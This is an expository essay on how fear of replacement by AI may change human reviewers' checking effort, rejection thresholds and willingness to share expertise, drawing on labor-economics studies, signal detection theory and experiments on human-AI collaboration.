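Effort changes smoothly in this model, but it could drop suddenly if reviewers can get an AI to do the checking. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models the peer review of scientific papers, where reviewers get little or no pay and can have an AI write a plausible report. Up to a certain level of AI capability, only conscientious people accept invitations to review, and they read the paper. Past that level, people who would have declined start accepting and submit AI-written reports. The journal gets more willing reviewers, but their average effort drops abruptly. Something similar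 might happen with raters who have to justify each verdict in writing, if the written reasons are the employer's main evidence that they did the work.

### When the threat makes reviewers check better

So far, we have assumed that h is the same for good and bad reviewers. But if a company keeps its best reviewers for the hardest cases, the prospect of keeping their jobs by reviewing well can outweigh the weaker fear of dismissal.

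To put this in the model, suppose that each fault a reviewer catches in an audit raises the chance of surviving automation by k. The term d(1 − h)V then becomes [d(1 − h) + k]V. In the example with a 90% chance of replacement and a 5% AI error rate, suppose catching a fault raises the chance of keeping the job from 10% to 60%, so k is 0.5. Effort then rises from 0.17 to 0.87, slightly more than the 0.80 of a reviewer whose job is safe. The threat of replacement increases effort above that of a reviewer with a safe job when k is greater than d × h, which is 0.45 in this example.

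That condition is hard to meet, because reviewers have to believe that some jobs will survive, that managers will fill them according to how well reviewers check, and that managers can measure this.

The number k could even be negative. If the AI learns from corrections, each fault a reviewer corrects brings their replacement a little closer. The effect is tiny for one rater among thousands, so it gives that person almost no selfish reason to miss faults. It could matter more to one of the few specialists able to teach the system a particular skill.

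### Studies of workers who could be dismissed

Economists have tested part of this reasoning by studying what happens when employers gain or lose the power to dismiss people. *Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004) followed 858 people whom a large Italian bank hired between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will for the first three months, after which Italian law gave them some of the strongest protection against dismissal in the developed world.

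The new staff missed 0.68% of their working time through illness during probation and 1.50% once they had job protection, or about 1.6 and 3.6 days in a year of 240 working days. The increase remained when Ichino and Riphahn controlled for the season, branch characteristics and the passage of time. They compared the same people before and after the change, so differences between cautious and careless workers can't explain the increase.

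Comparisons between different workers gave similar results, though they are weaker evidence. German public employees who were very hard to dismiss missed about 5.8% of their working time, compared with 4.2% for private-sector workers, after adjustment for age, health, education and type of job. Italian workers in larger firms, where the law protects them better, missed 2.7%, compared with 1.6% in small firms.

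Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, studied a new 2004 agreement that let school principals in Chicago dismiss teachers with less than five years' experience for any reason and without a hearing. Teacher absences fell by roughly 10%, and the share of teachers who were frequently absent fell by 25%. Most of this decline happened because the mix of teachers changed. The effect on individual teachers' effort was modest, and the evidence for it comes from young teachers without tenure.

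These studies support the idea that people try harder when they could lose their jobs for not trying. But the bank's new staff could avoid dismissal by turning up, and most could expect a long career if they did. In the model's terms, the studies vary d, the chance that poor work leads to dismissal. Replacement by AI raises h, the chance of losing the job regardless of how well one works, which stays low in these studies.

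The formal model in Ichino and Riphahn implies that a higher h would have the opposite effect. In that model, workers weigh the pleasure of a day off against the risk of losing what the job would bring them in future. A separate risk that the job will end anyway reduces what they stand to lose, so they should take more days off. The paper doesn't test this, and neither does Jacob.

Absence is also a poor proxy for checking effort because managers can see it much more easily than they can see careless checking. A moderator who fears dismissal may come in with a cold and then approve everything at a glance. Ichino and Riphahn warn that people who work while mildly ill may get worse and be less productive later, and may infect their colleagues. The modest effect on individual teachers in Chicago also suggests that when a stricter employer gets better results, much of the improvement may come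 from who stays in the job rather than from each person working harder.

### Effort also falls when no job is at risk

Several experiments have measured how people's effort changes when an AI system or robot has done part of the work and nobody is threatening their jobs. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and the students had to move a small window over them with the mouse to see any part clearly, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with the defects marked.

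The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed five on the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, a miss rate of 34%, while those who worked alone found 4.2, a miss rate of 16%.

Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues conclude that students in the robot group kept up the physical search but paid less attention to what they saw. A company that tracks mouse movements or time per item to check that its reviewers are working would have had trouble noticing the difference.

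Lower motivation is only one possible explanation. Students working alone had been finding defects throughout, but those in the robot group had found nothing new on 240 boards and may have stopped expecting to. The study is also small, and five defects are not many. But the students were earning course credits, and none of them stood to lose a job to the robot.

How hard a second inspector works seems to depend on how reliable the first one is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of pairs of human inspectors, notes that earlier experiments found no loss of effort when the first inspector was moderately reliable. It also notes that a bad partner can make people try harder.

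In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with AI and 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software job that required mathematical skill. The résumés described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua knew who had that skill. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from a perfect, a good or a weaker system, and knew which kind they had. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, the weaker system was right 75% of the time.

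Recruiters with the better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically, even though they had an incentive to choose the best candidates. Incentive collapse would predict this lower effort. Recruiters with the weaker AI also improved with practice.

The paper explains the result with a model in which a recruiter can spend effort C to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. The effort is worthwhile only when the AI's estimate of the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, a recruiter whose AI always has 80% confidence in its prediction will check every candidate and always be right, while one whose AI always has 95% confidence will check nobody and be wrong about one candidate in twenty. Combined accuracy therefore falls as the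 AI improves from a low level, and recovers only once the AI is nearly perfect.

The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better AI, so employers can't assume that assigning the review to experts solves the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. The paper recommends automating the cases in which the AI is confident and leaving the uncertain ones to people. This would save reviewers from searching for very rare errors, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

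People in these experiments had good reason to trust the machine, but effort can also fall when they don't. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half were told that AI software had written them and half that a marketing professional had. At the end, participants could suggest their own slogan.

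About 26% did. The AI label reduced the share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%, although people who saw it thought less of the slogans and trusted the author less. They also found the task slightly less meaningful. One explanation is that people see less point in adding their own ideas once a machine has done the creative part.

The finding is less solid than the size of the sample suggests. The drop was about 4.5 points among the Dutch and close to zero among the Americans, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that the task was short and that participants never worked with an AI system. Writing an optional slogan is also extra effort, which differs from careful checking. Nikolova and colleagues also describe an experiment with the opposite result. People who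 thought AI had written a short story later transcribed about 19% more words than those who thought a person had written it, but only people who had chosen to read on did the transcription.

### What this means for blaming insecurity

Suppose a company installs a better AI, tells its moderators that most of them will lose their jobs within a year, and then finds that they miss twice as many violations. The better AI could explain the increase even without the announcement. In the circuit-board experiment, the miss rate doubled because a reliable robot had inspected the boards first, and no job losses had been announced.

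Even a good experiment may not separate the two causes completely. Dell'Acqua varied only the quality of the AI, but a recruiter who hears that the AI is excellent may also conclude that the profession needs fewer recruiters. If so, some of the lost effort could come from worry about the future. Nobody threatened these recruiters' jobs, so the effect was probably small, but the design can't rule it out.

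Under the illustrative model, if the threat of replacement makes reviewers less careful by weakening dismissal as a punishment, it should do the most harm where managers audit often and act on what they find. Where nobody audits, reviewers have no financial reason to be careful, so the threat cannot weaken one. If insecure reviewers check worse there too, the more likely reasons are stress, or resentment that has weakened their conscience.

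The damage should also depend on the AI's error rate. In the table, raising the chance of replacement from zero to 90% adds 31.5 missed faults per 1,000 outputs when the AI's error rate is 5%, but only 1.3 when it is 1%. Reviewers have most reason to expect replacement when the AI is already good, and by then they have little effort left to withdraw. On a platform that handles a million items a day, 1.3 per 1,000 is still 1,300 more missed faults a day.

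## Whether threatened reviewers reject too much or too little

A reviewer who puts in less effort misses more faults. But a threatened reviewer can also put in as much effort as before and reach different verdicts, because rejecting or approving work may itself help to save their job.

### Seeing less and judging differently

Suppose an AI system produces 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. A baseline reviewer catches 80 of the faults and wrongly rejects 95 of the 1,900 sound outputs. If this reviewer disengages, they might catch only 50 faults and still wrongly reject 95 sound outputs. If they instead start rejecting anything doubtful, they might catch 95 faults but wrongly reject 380 sound outputs.

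Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two changes. It assumes that every output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to set a threshold and reject whatever looks more suspicious than that. The reviewer's ability is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations and written d′. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group, then

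d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 95% gives 1.64, while 20% and 5% give −0.84 and −1.64.

The baseline reviewer catches 80% of the faults and rejects 5% of the sound outputs, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. For the disengaged reviewer, d′ is 0 + 1.64, or about 1.6. For the strict reviewer, it is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5 again. The strict reviewer tells good outputs from bad as well as the baseline reviewer does but rejects more readily, which is a threshold shift.

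Thresholds can also move the other way, and a reviewer can change in both respects at once. The last two rows of the table follow from the same formula.

| Reviewer | d′ | Faults caught (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 1,900) | Wrong verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5 | 80 | 95 | 115 |
| Disengaged | 1.6 | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Stricter | 2.5 | 95 | 380 | 385 |
| More lenient | 2.5 | 56 | 19 | 63 |
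| Disengaged and stricter | 1.6 | 79 | 380 | 401 |

Disengagement lets 30 more faults through, and the only gain is the effort the reviewer saves. A threshold shift trades missed faults against false alarms. The strict reviewer catches 15 more faults than the baseline reviewer but raises 285 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra fault caught. That is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. The lenient reviewer misses 24 more faults than the baseline reviewer but raises 76 fewer false alarms, which is an improvement if a miss does less than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

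An employer that counts only misses can easily misread these patterns. The lenient reviewer catches about as few faults as the disengaged one but has lost no ability. A reviewer who has become both disengaged and strict catches 79 faults, so the employer would see no change in misses.

### Motives to reject and motives to approve

Each error a reviewer reports is evidence that the AI still needs a person to check it. If the employer plans to automate the checking once reviewers' verdicts show that the AI performs well enough, reviewers can delay the change by rejecting more. An overseer who overrides outputs to feel needed, as in the example from Sterz and colleagues, would also reject more, but for a less calculated reason.

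Other incentives favor approval, especially for contractors. Rejecting usually takes longer than approving because the reviewer has to explain or correct something, so productivity targets discourage rejection, as the extra typing did in the *Bias in the Loop* experiment. A vendor that renews raters' contracts based on how often they agree with the AI discourages rejection even more directly.

Comparing verdicts with reference answers can have the same effect when faults are rare. In the example above, a reviewer who approves everything unread matches a perfect answer key on 1,900 of the 2,000 outputs. The baseline reviewer matches it on 1,885 and the strict one on 1,615. If contract renewals depend on this score, a careful reviewer is more likely to lose the job than one who reads nothing.

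For most raters, the motives to approve are probably stronger. A few hundred extra rejections from one rater among thousands will not delay anyone's replacement, but they could ruin that rater's own score. On a small team of product-risk staff, however, a few people's verdicts could noticeably change how well the AI seems to be doing. Job insecurity might therefore make contract raters more lenient and product-risk specialists stricter, although nobody seems to have tested this.

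### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

People may reject an AI's advice in order to look good, even when doing so makes their work worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports a field experiment with 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labor market. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could switch if the two differed. Everyone knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

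The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to come back at double the pay. A human resources specialist would score the workers to help decide who got one. Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew that the specialist had been told to favor whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI help, so the stated criterion gave them no reason to avoid the AI.

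Workers whose use of the AI was visible switched to its answer on 26.2% of the images, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their final accuracy was 76.4% instead of 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which recommendations to refuse. When Almog simulated the other group refusing more recommendations at random, its accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

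In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is below κ, the AI's chance of being right. A worker who expects to lose points for switching uses a lower cutoff, κ − λ, where λ is the expected penalty in units of accuracy. If κ is 85% and λ is 10 percentage points, the cutoff is 75%, so a worker who is 80% sure of their answer will keep it even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

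The workers had some reason to expect a penalty for using the AI. Almog asked returning workers to score one another's profiles and paid them more if they ended up with an accurate partner. They deducted slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. Workers who knew that Almog had vouched for their track record to the specialist avoided the AI just as much as those who didn't. They seem to have worried mainly about looking unsure of themselves. When workers could choose a trait for their public feedback, 26% of those who expected the feedback to reveal their AI use chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 12% of those whose AI use would stay private.

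This experiment tests people's concern about how an evaluator sees them, which is different from fear of replacement. Almog fixed the share of second-job offers partly so that workers would not worry that following the AI could reduce the work available. The threat of replacement might well strengthen the concern, since a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the AI looks easy to replace, but the experiment didn't test that. The direction of the effect also depends on the evaluator. A vendor that rewards agreement with the AI would presumably make workers switch more.

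Refusing the AI's advice made the workers less accurate here because the AI was much better at the task than they were; unaided, they got about 55% of the images right. Reviewers who are better than the AI at finding its faults would lose less accuracy by trusting themselves.

### Which mistake causes more trouble

Professional tennis provides good evidence of how people change their threshold when someone can overturn their decisions, because cameras record where each ball lands. From 2006, many tournaments let players challenge an official's call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, settle it in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' initial calls in 109 men's matches without these challenges and 589 with them. Unlike in AI review, the machine checks the person.

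After challenges were introduced, officials called more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not get worse, so officials don't seem to have stopped paying attention and relied on the cameras instead.

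Officials probably made this shift because a mistaken "out" call causes them more trouble. If a player successfully challenges a mistaken "in" call, the ball was out and the point is usually over. A mistaken "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. The chance of exposure seems to have mattered less, since officials moved toward mistaken "in" calls even though challenges corrected 34% of those and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls.

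Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences between them could have contributed. The gap between the changes on the two sides of the line was 14.5 points in the full data. It fell to 10.2 points, and was no longer statistically significant, when Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed both with and without challenges. But within matches, officials also became less likely to make the same kind of mistake on later close balls after a challenge overturned a call, and they adjusted more after a mistaken "out" call.

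Reviewers of AI may try hardest to avoid the mistakes that have the most consequences for them. If a wrong rejection brings a client's complaint the same afternoon, while a wrong approval causes trouble months later or never, they will probably approve more. This could happen even where nobody's job is at risk. The threat of losing their job would make reviewers more eager to avoid whichever mistake their manager notices, so it could lead them to reject either more or less.

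### People who know they are training an AI

Some reviewers believe that their verdicts will train the system that replaces them. Three papers by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis show that people may decide differently when an AI is learning from them, although the experiments did not threaten participants' jobs. The experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both players with nothing.

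*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) first tested 213 people, who each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. About half knew that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $1 to $3, and so gave up money. They responded to offers of $4 to $6 the same way as everyone else. A second experiment found that people also gave up money to train an AI that only other people would face.

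The change in behavior can outlast the training. In five experiments reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), some participants later played again, knowing that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI before still behaved differently. A rater who becomes stricter while training one model might therefore remain strict on the next project.

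People training an AI don't seem to be very strategic, so threatened reviewers may be less likely to teach it badly on purpose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) found in three experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, that participants rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more, both immediately and later. They seem to have followed their sense of fairness instead of calculating. The researchers had not asked participants in earlier experiments about their motives, but Kool suggests in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that these participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

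People might calculate more carefully if their income depended on it. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one round, at most 30 cents. The game also has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether people who know they are training an AI become better or worse at recognizing faults.

### Judging a machine that threatens the profession

No published experiment appears to have told professionals that an AI system threatens their jobs and then measured how accurately they judged its output. The closest studies each lack part of that design.

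Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Will people embrace AI art?*, varied the threat of replacement. They showed 120 Chinese university students 40 pairs of paintings. AI had made all the paintings, but one in each pair was labeled as the work of a company's artists and the other as the work of AI. Half of the students read that the company might buy the AI to assist its artists, and the rest read that the company might cut the number of artists if the AI performed well. The second group chose the AI-labeled painting less often on all four questions: which painting was more creative, which was more beautiful, which was more delicate, and which they preferred.

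The threat therefore shifted the students' verdicts against the AI, but the jobs at risk were other people's. Since the instructions implied that a poor result for the AI might save the artists' jobs, the students may have acted out of sympathy. There is also no right answer to which of two paintings is more creative. In another experiment by the same researchers, which did not mention replacement, an AI label did not significantly change 102 students' ratings of how new and useful some scientific ideas were. People may be harsher on AI mainly when judging matters of taste, such as the advertising slogans in the experiment by Nikolova and colleagues.

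Translators who correct machine translations are much closer to reviewers of AI. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, hired 11 professional translators to correct machine translations of legal contracts from English into Spanish. Before starting, the translators rated how strongly they agreed that machine translation threatens the sustainability of their profession. An expert then scored the finished texts. Translators who saw more of a threat produced less fluent texts, with a correlation of −0.37.

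This is weak evidence that the threat itself harmed their work. The correlation uses scores for 13 texts from each of only 11 translators, and the repeated scores make it look more certain than it is. Struggling with the software could also have led translators to fear it, rather than the reverse. A fluency score doesn't show whether a translator left the machine's clumsy sentences alone or spoiled good ones, so the results can't be used to distinguish a lenient translator from an overly strict one.

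Professionals may sometimes be more lenient when correcting a text they know came from a machine. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality...*, describe a 2020 experiment in which Daems and Macken misled some professional translators about who had produced a text. The translators made the most changes to a machine translation, and improved it the most, when they thought a person had written it. When they knew a machine had produced it, perhaps they expected less of it or thought it needed only light correction.

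Research on doctors has mostly measured attitudes. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of medical students and professionals, found that those who saw AI as a threat to their professional identity were more resistant to it. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) used invented scenarios to study how an AI system's design affects physicians' trust and sense of threat. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed one group about threats to their identity and had a separate group of clinicians rate AI-supported decisions, so it cannot link the sense of threat to the ratings. A doctor who resists AI might reject its good advice as well as its bad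 advice, or might just check it more carefully. To find out which, a study would have to count how often doctors reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice, and none of these studies is designed to do that.

### When extra rejections could help

A stricter reviewer makes a system safer if the old threshold was too lenient for the harm at stake. In the example with 2,000 outputs, the baseline threshold is best if a miss does about 7 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the strict threshold is best if it does about 52 times as much. Even the baseline reviewer may be too strict for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. But if a chatbot suggests drug doses, a false alarm may take five minutes of a pharmacist's time, while a miss could kill someone. If the hospital had set the threshold with speed in mind, reviewers who reject more to protect their jobs could save lives.

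Even then, rechecking the rejections takes time. At five minutes each, the baseline reviewer's 175 take about 15 hours and the strict reviewer's 475 take about 40. Suppose the employer pays for only 15 hours and releases whatever nobody has rechecked. If the staff pick rejections at random, they will get through 175 of the strict reviewer's 475 and find about 35 faults, compared with 80 among the baseline reviewer's rejections. Extra rejections help only if the employer holds back every rejected output or pays for the extra checking.

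Wrongful rejections can also harm the next version of the AI. Sound outputs make up 80% of the strict reviewer's rejections, compared with 54% of the baseline reviewer's. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to avoid many good answers.

The tennis study shows how much the balance of harms can matter. Almog and colleagues estimate how much camera review is worth, first assuming that officials call as they did before review and then using their actual calls under review. If both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the change in officials' behavior justifies spending about 32% more. But if an uncorrected mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the same change makes review less valuable.

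All of this assumes that a stricter reviewer rejects the most suspicious of the outputs they used to approve. A reviewer who wants to prove that people are still needed may instead reject outputs with faults that are easy to show a manager, such as a clumsy sentence, and miss a subtly wrong drug dose that might take half an hour to find and confirm. They could reject hundreds more outputs without catching any more of the dangerous ones.

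## Whether threatened workers hold back what they know

A reviewer can get every verdict right and still withhold knowledge the employer needs. Suppose a hospital reviewer rejects a chatbot's answer about a child's medicine. The reviewer could write only "wrong dose", or could add that the chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms when a parent gives the child's weight in pounds. Only the longer note helps a colleague spot the next such answer or an engineer fix the cause.

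Knowledge withholding means keeping back expertise, reasons or documentation that an employer could use to train a replacement. Reviewers' notes grow into lists of unusual cases and written rules, which employers use to teach new reviewers. The notes are also good training material for an automated reviewer, as the written critiques of video captions were.

Withholding knowledge is hard to detect because it doesn't add errors to the reviewer's own decisions. Suppose ten moderators share a queue equally, and only one knows that a harmless-looking phrase is an offer to sell drugs. That moderator removes every such post they see, so an audit of their decisions would find no mistakes, but the nine-tenths of these posts that go to the other moderators stay up.

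### What people do when they learn that their work can train AI

The economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li tested whether people share less once they know what their employer could do with records of their work. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the March 2026 version of their study. The 971 participants were paid survey-takers on the platform Prolific. A randomly chosen half watched a video explaining that AI can learn from records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. The rest watched a similar video that left this out.

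The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. In the group that had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. The first group was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay. With roughly 485 people in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

These people faced a form of replacement threat, since an AI that imitates survey takers could reduce demand for them. But they gave up only $10 by refusing and did not risk annoying a manager. A quarter of the comparison group also refused, so people evidently had other reasons to say no, and the video may have increased worries about privacy as well as about work. Reviewers who withhold are also in a different position, because they have to leave things out while doing the job rather than decline to sell answers they have already given.

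An earlier draft, *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), found a much smaller effect on actual sharing. The researchers surveyed 1,039 full-time American employees and simply asked to use that day's answers to develop AI. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%, which was marginally significant. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier video drew its examples from office work, such as expense reports and slide decks, while the later one told people about their own survey answers.

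The draft also reports that most people said they had expertise in their main jobs that their employer had not recorded. More than 80% said this about areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects. The video raised an index of unwillingness to share such knowledge by 35%. The index combined five refusals, such as declining to document one's work in detail or to record a demonstration of it, and only one of the five rose significantly on its own.

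People who saw the video were hardly more likely than the others to say they would lower the quality of their work if their employer monitored them more. This suggests that a reviewer might keep giving correct verdicts while writing less down, although few people would admit in a survey that they planned to do bad work. CIRHR's *Labor as Capital* (2026), the abstract of a University of Toronto seminar on the study, is more cautious than the draft. It reports that workers believe they have a lot of freedom to withhold knowledge, which does not mean that they withhold it.

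Most participants in the 2025 survey managed someone, and the salaried ones earned $86,502 on average. They are more like a technology company's own risk staff than like raters paid $15 an hour.

### Why withholding can pay

Cullen and colleagues model the decision with one firm and several workers over two periods. In the first period, the firm agrees on a wage with each worker, who then chooses how much knowledge to reveal in work that the firm records. The wage can't depend on that choice because the firm doesn't know what the worker knows. The firm then trains an AI on the records. In the second period, they bargain again, but the firm can now fall back on the AI if they fail to agree.

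If the firm owns the records, a worker's wage in the second period is

γ × (θ − α)

or zero if α is larger than θ. Here θ is what the worker can produce, α is what the AI can produce without the worker, and γ is the worker's share of the gain from reaching a deal.

Suppose a specialist reviewer can produce 100 and is paid half of what they add beyond what AI can produce alone. Without AI, the wage is 50. If the specialist has revealed everything and the AI can produce 60 alone, the wage falls to 20. The specialist therefore does better by revealing nothing if hiding the knowledge costs them less than 30 and the second period matters to them as much as the first.

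Workers in the model who hide knowledge also produce less in the first period. If workers lose nothing by hiding knowledge and the AI could never outperform them, none of them reveals any. The firm then gets no output in the first period and no useful AI in the second, so both the firm and the workers end up worse off than if the technology didn't exist. Reviewers may find it easier to hide what they know than the workers in the model do, because a correct verdict with a two-word explanation still looks like complete work.

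Workers gain very little by withholding knowledge if their colleagues have already taught the AI most of what it needs. So, as with correcting faults, specialists with rare knowledge have the most reason to hold back.

About 70% of the people who saw the video in the 2025 survey wanted the right to sell their own work data. In the model, this right could backfire. Suppose three reviewers know the same things, so that the AI learns as much from one of them as from all three. Each owns their records and can forbid the firm to use them. If one reviewer refuses, the firm can train an equally good AI on the other two reviewers' records, so refusing gives that reviewer no bargaining power.

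The table works this out for three such reviewers, who can each produce 100 and get half of the gain from a deal.

| Who controls the records | Wage if the AI can produce 60 | Wage if the AI can produce 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 50 | 50 |
| The firm, if the reviewers reveal everything | 20 | 0 |
| Each reviewer separately | 20 | 0 |
| The reviewers as a group | 50 | 60 |

Individual ownership removes the motive to withhold, because revealing more can no longer lower a reviewer's own wage. But each reviewer's records lower the wages of the other two, and no reviewer takes that into account. If the reviewers bargain as a group, the firm has no reviewers and no records when talks break down, so they share whatever the AI adds. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a real group might quarrel over the split, since some people's knowledge is worth far more than others'.

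The model deals with lower pay, and everyone in it still has a job in the second period. A reviewer who could delay dismissal by withholding knowledge has even more reason to do so than the workers in the model. A reviewer who will be dismissed on a fixed date regardless gains nothing from either hiding knowledge or writing careful notes. Like the model of checking effort, this one does not account for workers' conscience.

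### Sharing with colleagues and sharing with AI

People who withhold knowledge from an AI might dislike sharing it with anyone. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that the recipient is an AI. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing, and gave each a realistic problem from their own field. Those in human resources, for example, had to handle an employee's private complaint about a manager.

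Participants described what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned their responses into a list of reusable knowledge, which participants could correct. Finally, they decided whether to let their organization store the material for reuse. A randomly chosen half decided about reuse by human professionals, and the rest about reuse by AI systems.

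Of the 31 people asked to share with humans, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI. The difference is statistically significant (p = .026), but if one more person had agreed to share with AI, p would have been about .053, above the usual cutoff of .05. For written reasoning, the material most like a reviewer's notes, 27 of 31 shared with humans and 20 of 30 with AI, a gap that could be due to chance (p = .073).

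Fear of replacement seems to explain part of the difference. Five people in the AI group raised it without prompting, compared with one in the human group, and the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them. But others doubted that AI would use their knowledge well. One participant thought the extracted knowledge was fine for simple conversations but not for anything that required "interpreting nuance." A reviewer who withholds knowledge for that reason may be trying to protect users.

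More than three-quarters of the AI group agreed to share, though they could refuse. This suggests that most people don't instinctively guard their expertise from AI. But the participants already used AI often at work, and they were sharing an hour's thoughts about an invented case rather than knowledge built up over years. Song and colleagues add that people may have seen sharing as part of a paid study, and that workers may be more reluctant in a real workplace.

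The experiment separates two audiences, colleagues and AI, that reviewers usually have to address together. For example, a company's moderation guide may both instruct new moderators and train the AI that will replace them. A moderator who would gladly explain a difficult case to a colleague, but not to the AI, can keep it from the AI only by leaving it out of the guide, which also keeps it from new moderators.

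### Whether experts will teach their replacements anyway

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect experts to share too much of what they know rather than too little. They argue that senior professionals will rationally turn their experience into data that trains their replacements, which they call the Codifier's Curse. AI also takes over the entry-level work through which beginners become experts, so the supply of people who can check AI shrinks while the need for them grows.

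This argument's first assumption is that sharing is in each expert's interest. The model by Cullen and colleagues supports this for experts whose knowledge overlaps with that of others, because the AI will learn it from somebody and they may as well take the money. It also seems right for someone close to retirement. But an expert with rare knowledge, who hopes to stay and whose employer owns the records, does better by withholding.

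The argument also assumes that experts can put what they know into a form that AI can learn from. The professionals in the study by Song and colleagues made few changes to the language model's account of their knowledge, so unless they didn't bother to check it, the account probably included most of what they had said. But experts may leave out things they know and can't easily explain, and the account could not include those. An experienced reviewer may sense that an answer is wrong well before being able to say why, and may never write the reason down.

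Experts keep their knowledge after they write it down. A company loses its human checkers only if it then dismisses them, lets their skills decline or stops training new ones. The Codifier's Curse is therefore partly a prediction about what employers will do with the savings.

Both behaviors can weaken oversight, but at different times. If experts withhold what they know, new reviewers and automated ones have poor instructions from the start. If experts share everything and then lose their jobs, the instructions are good at first, but there may be nobody left who can tell when they are out of date.

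A field experiment could help show which is more common. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered the trial in July 2026 with a large consulting firm. The firm is inviting about 5,000 employees, in roughly 300 teams, to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. The trial randomizes two things:

- **Credit, by team:** Half of the employees can earn recognition and career advancement for the agents they create, along with intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The others don't hear about these rewards.
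- **Combining, by individual:** Half hear that the firm may merge similar agents, in which case the creators would share any credit. The other half hear that it will not, so they compete to build the best one.

The main outcome is whether employees sign up. They also say whether they would sign up if a given number of similar colleagues did, which tests the model's prediction that people share more readily when others have already shared. The trial runs until July 2027, and its registration lists no results.

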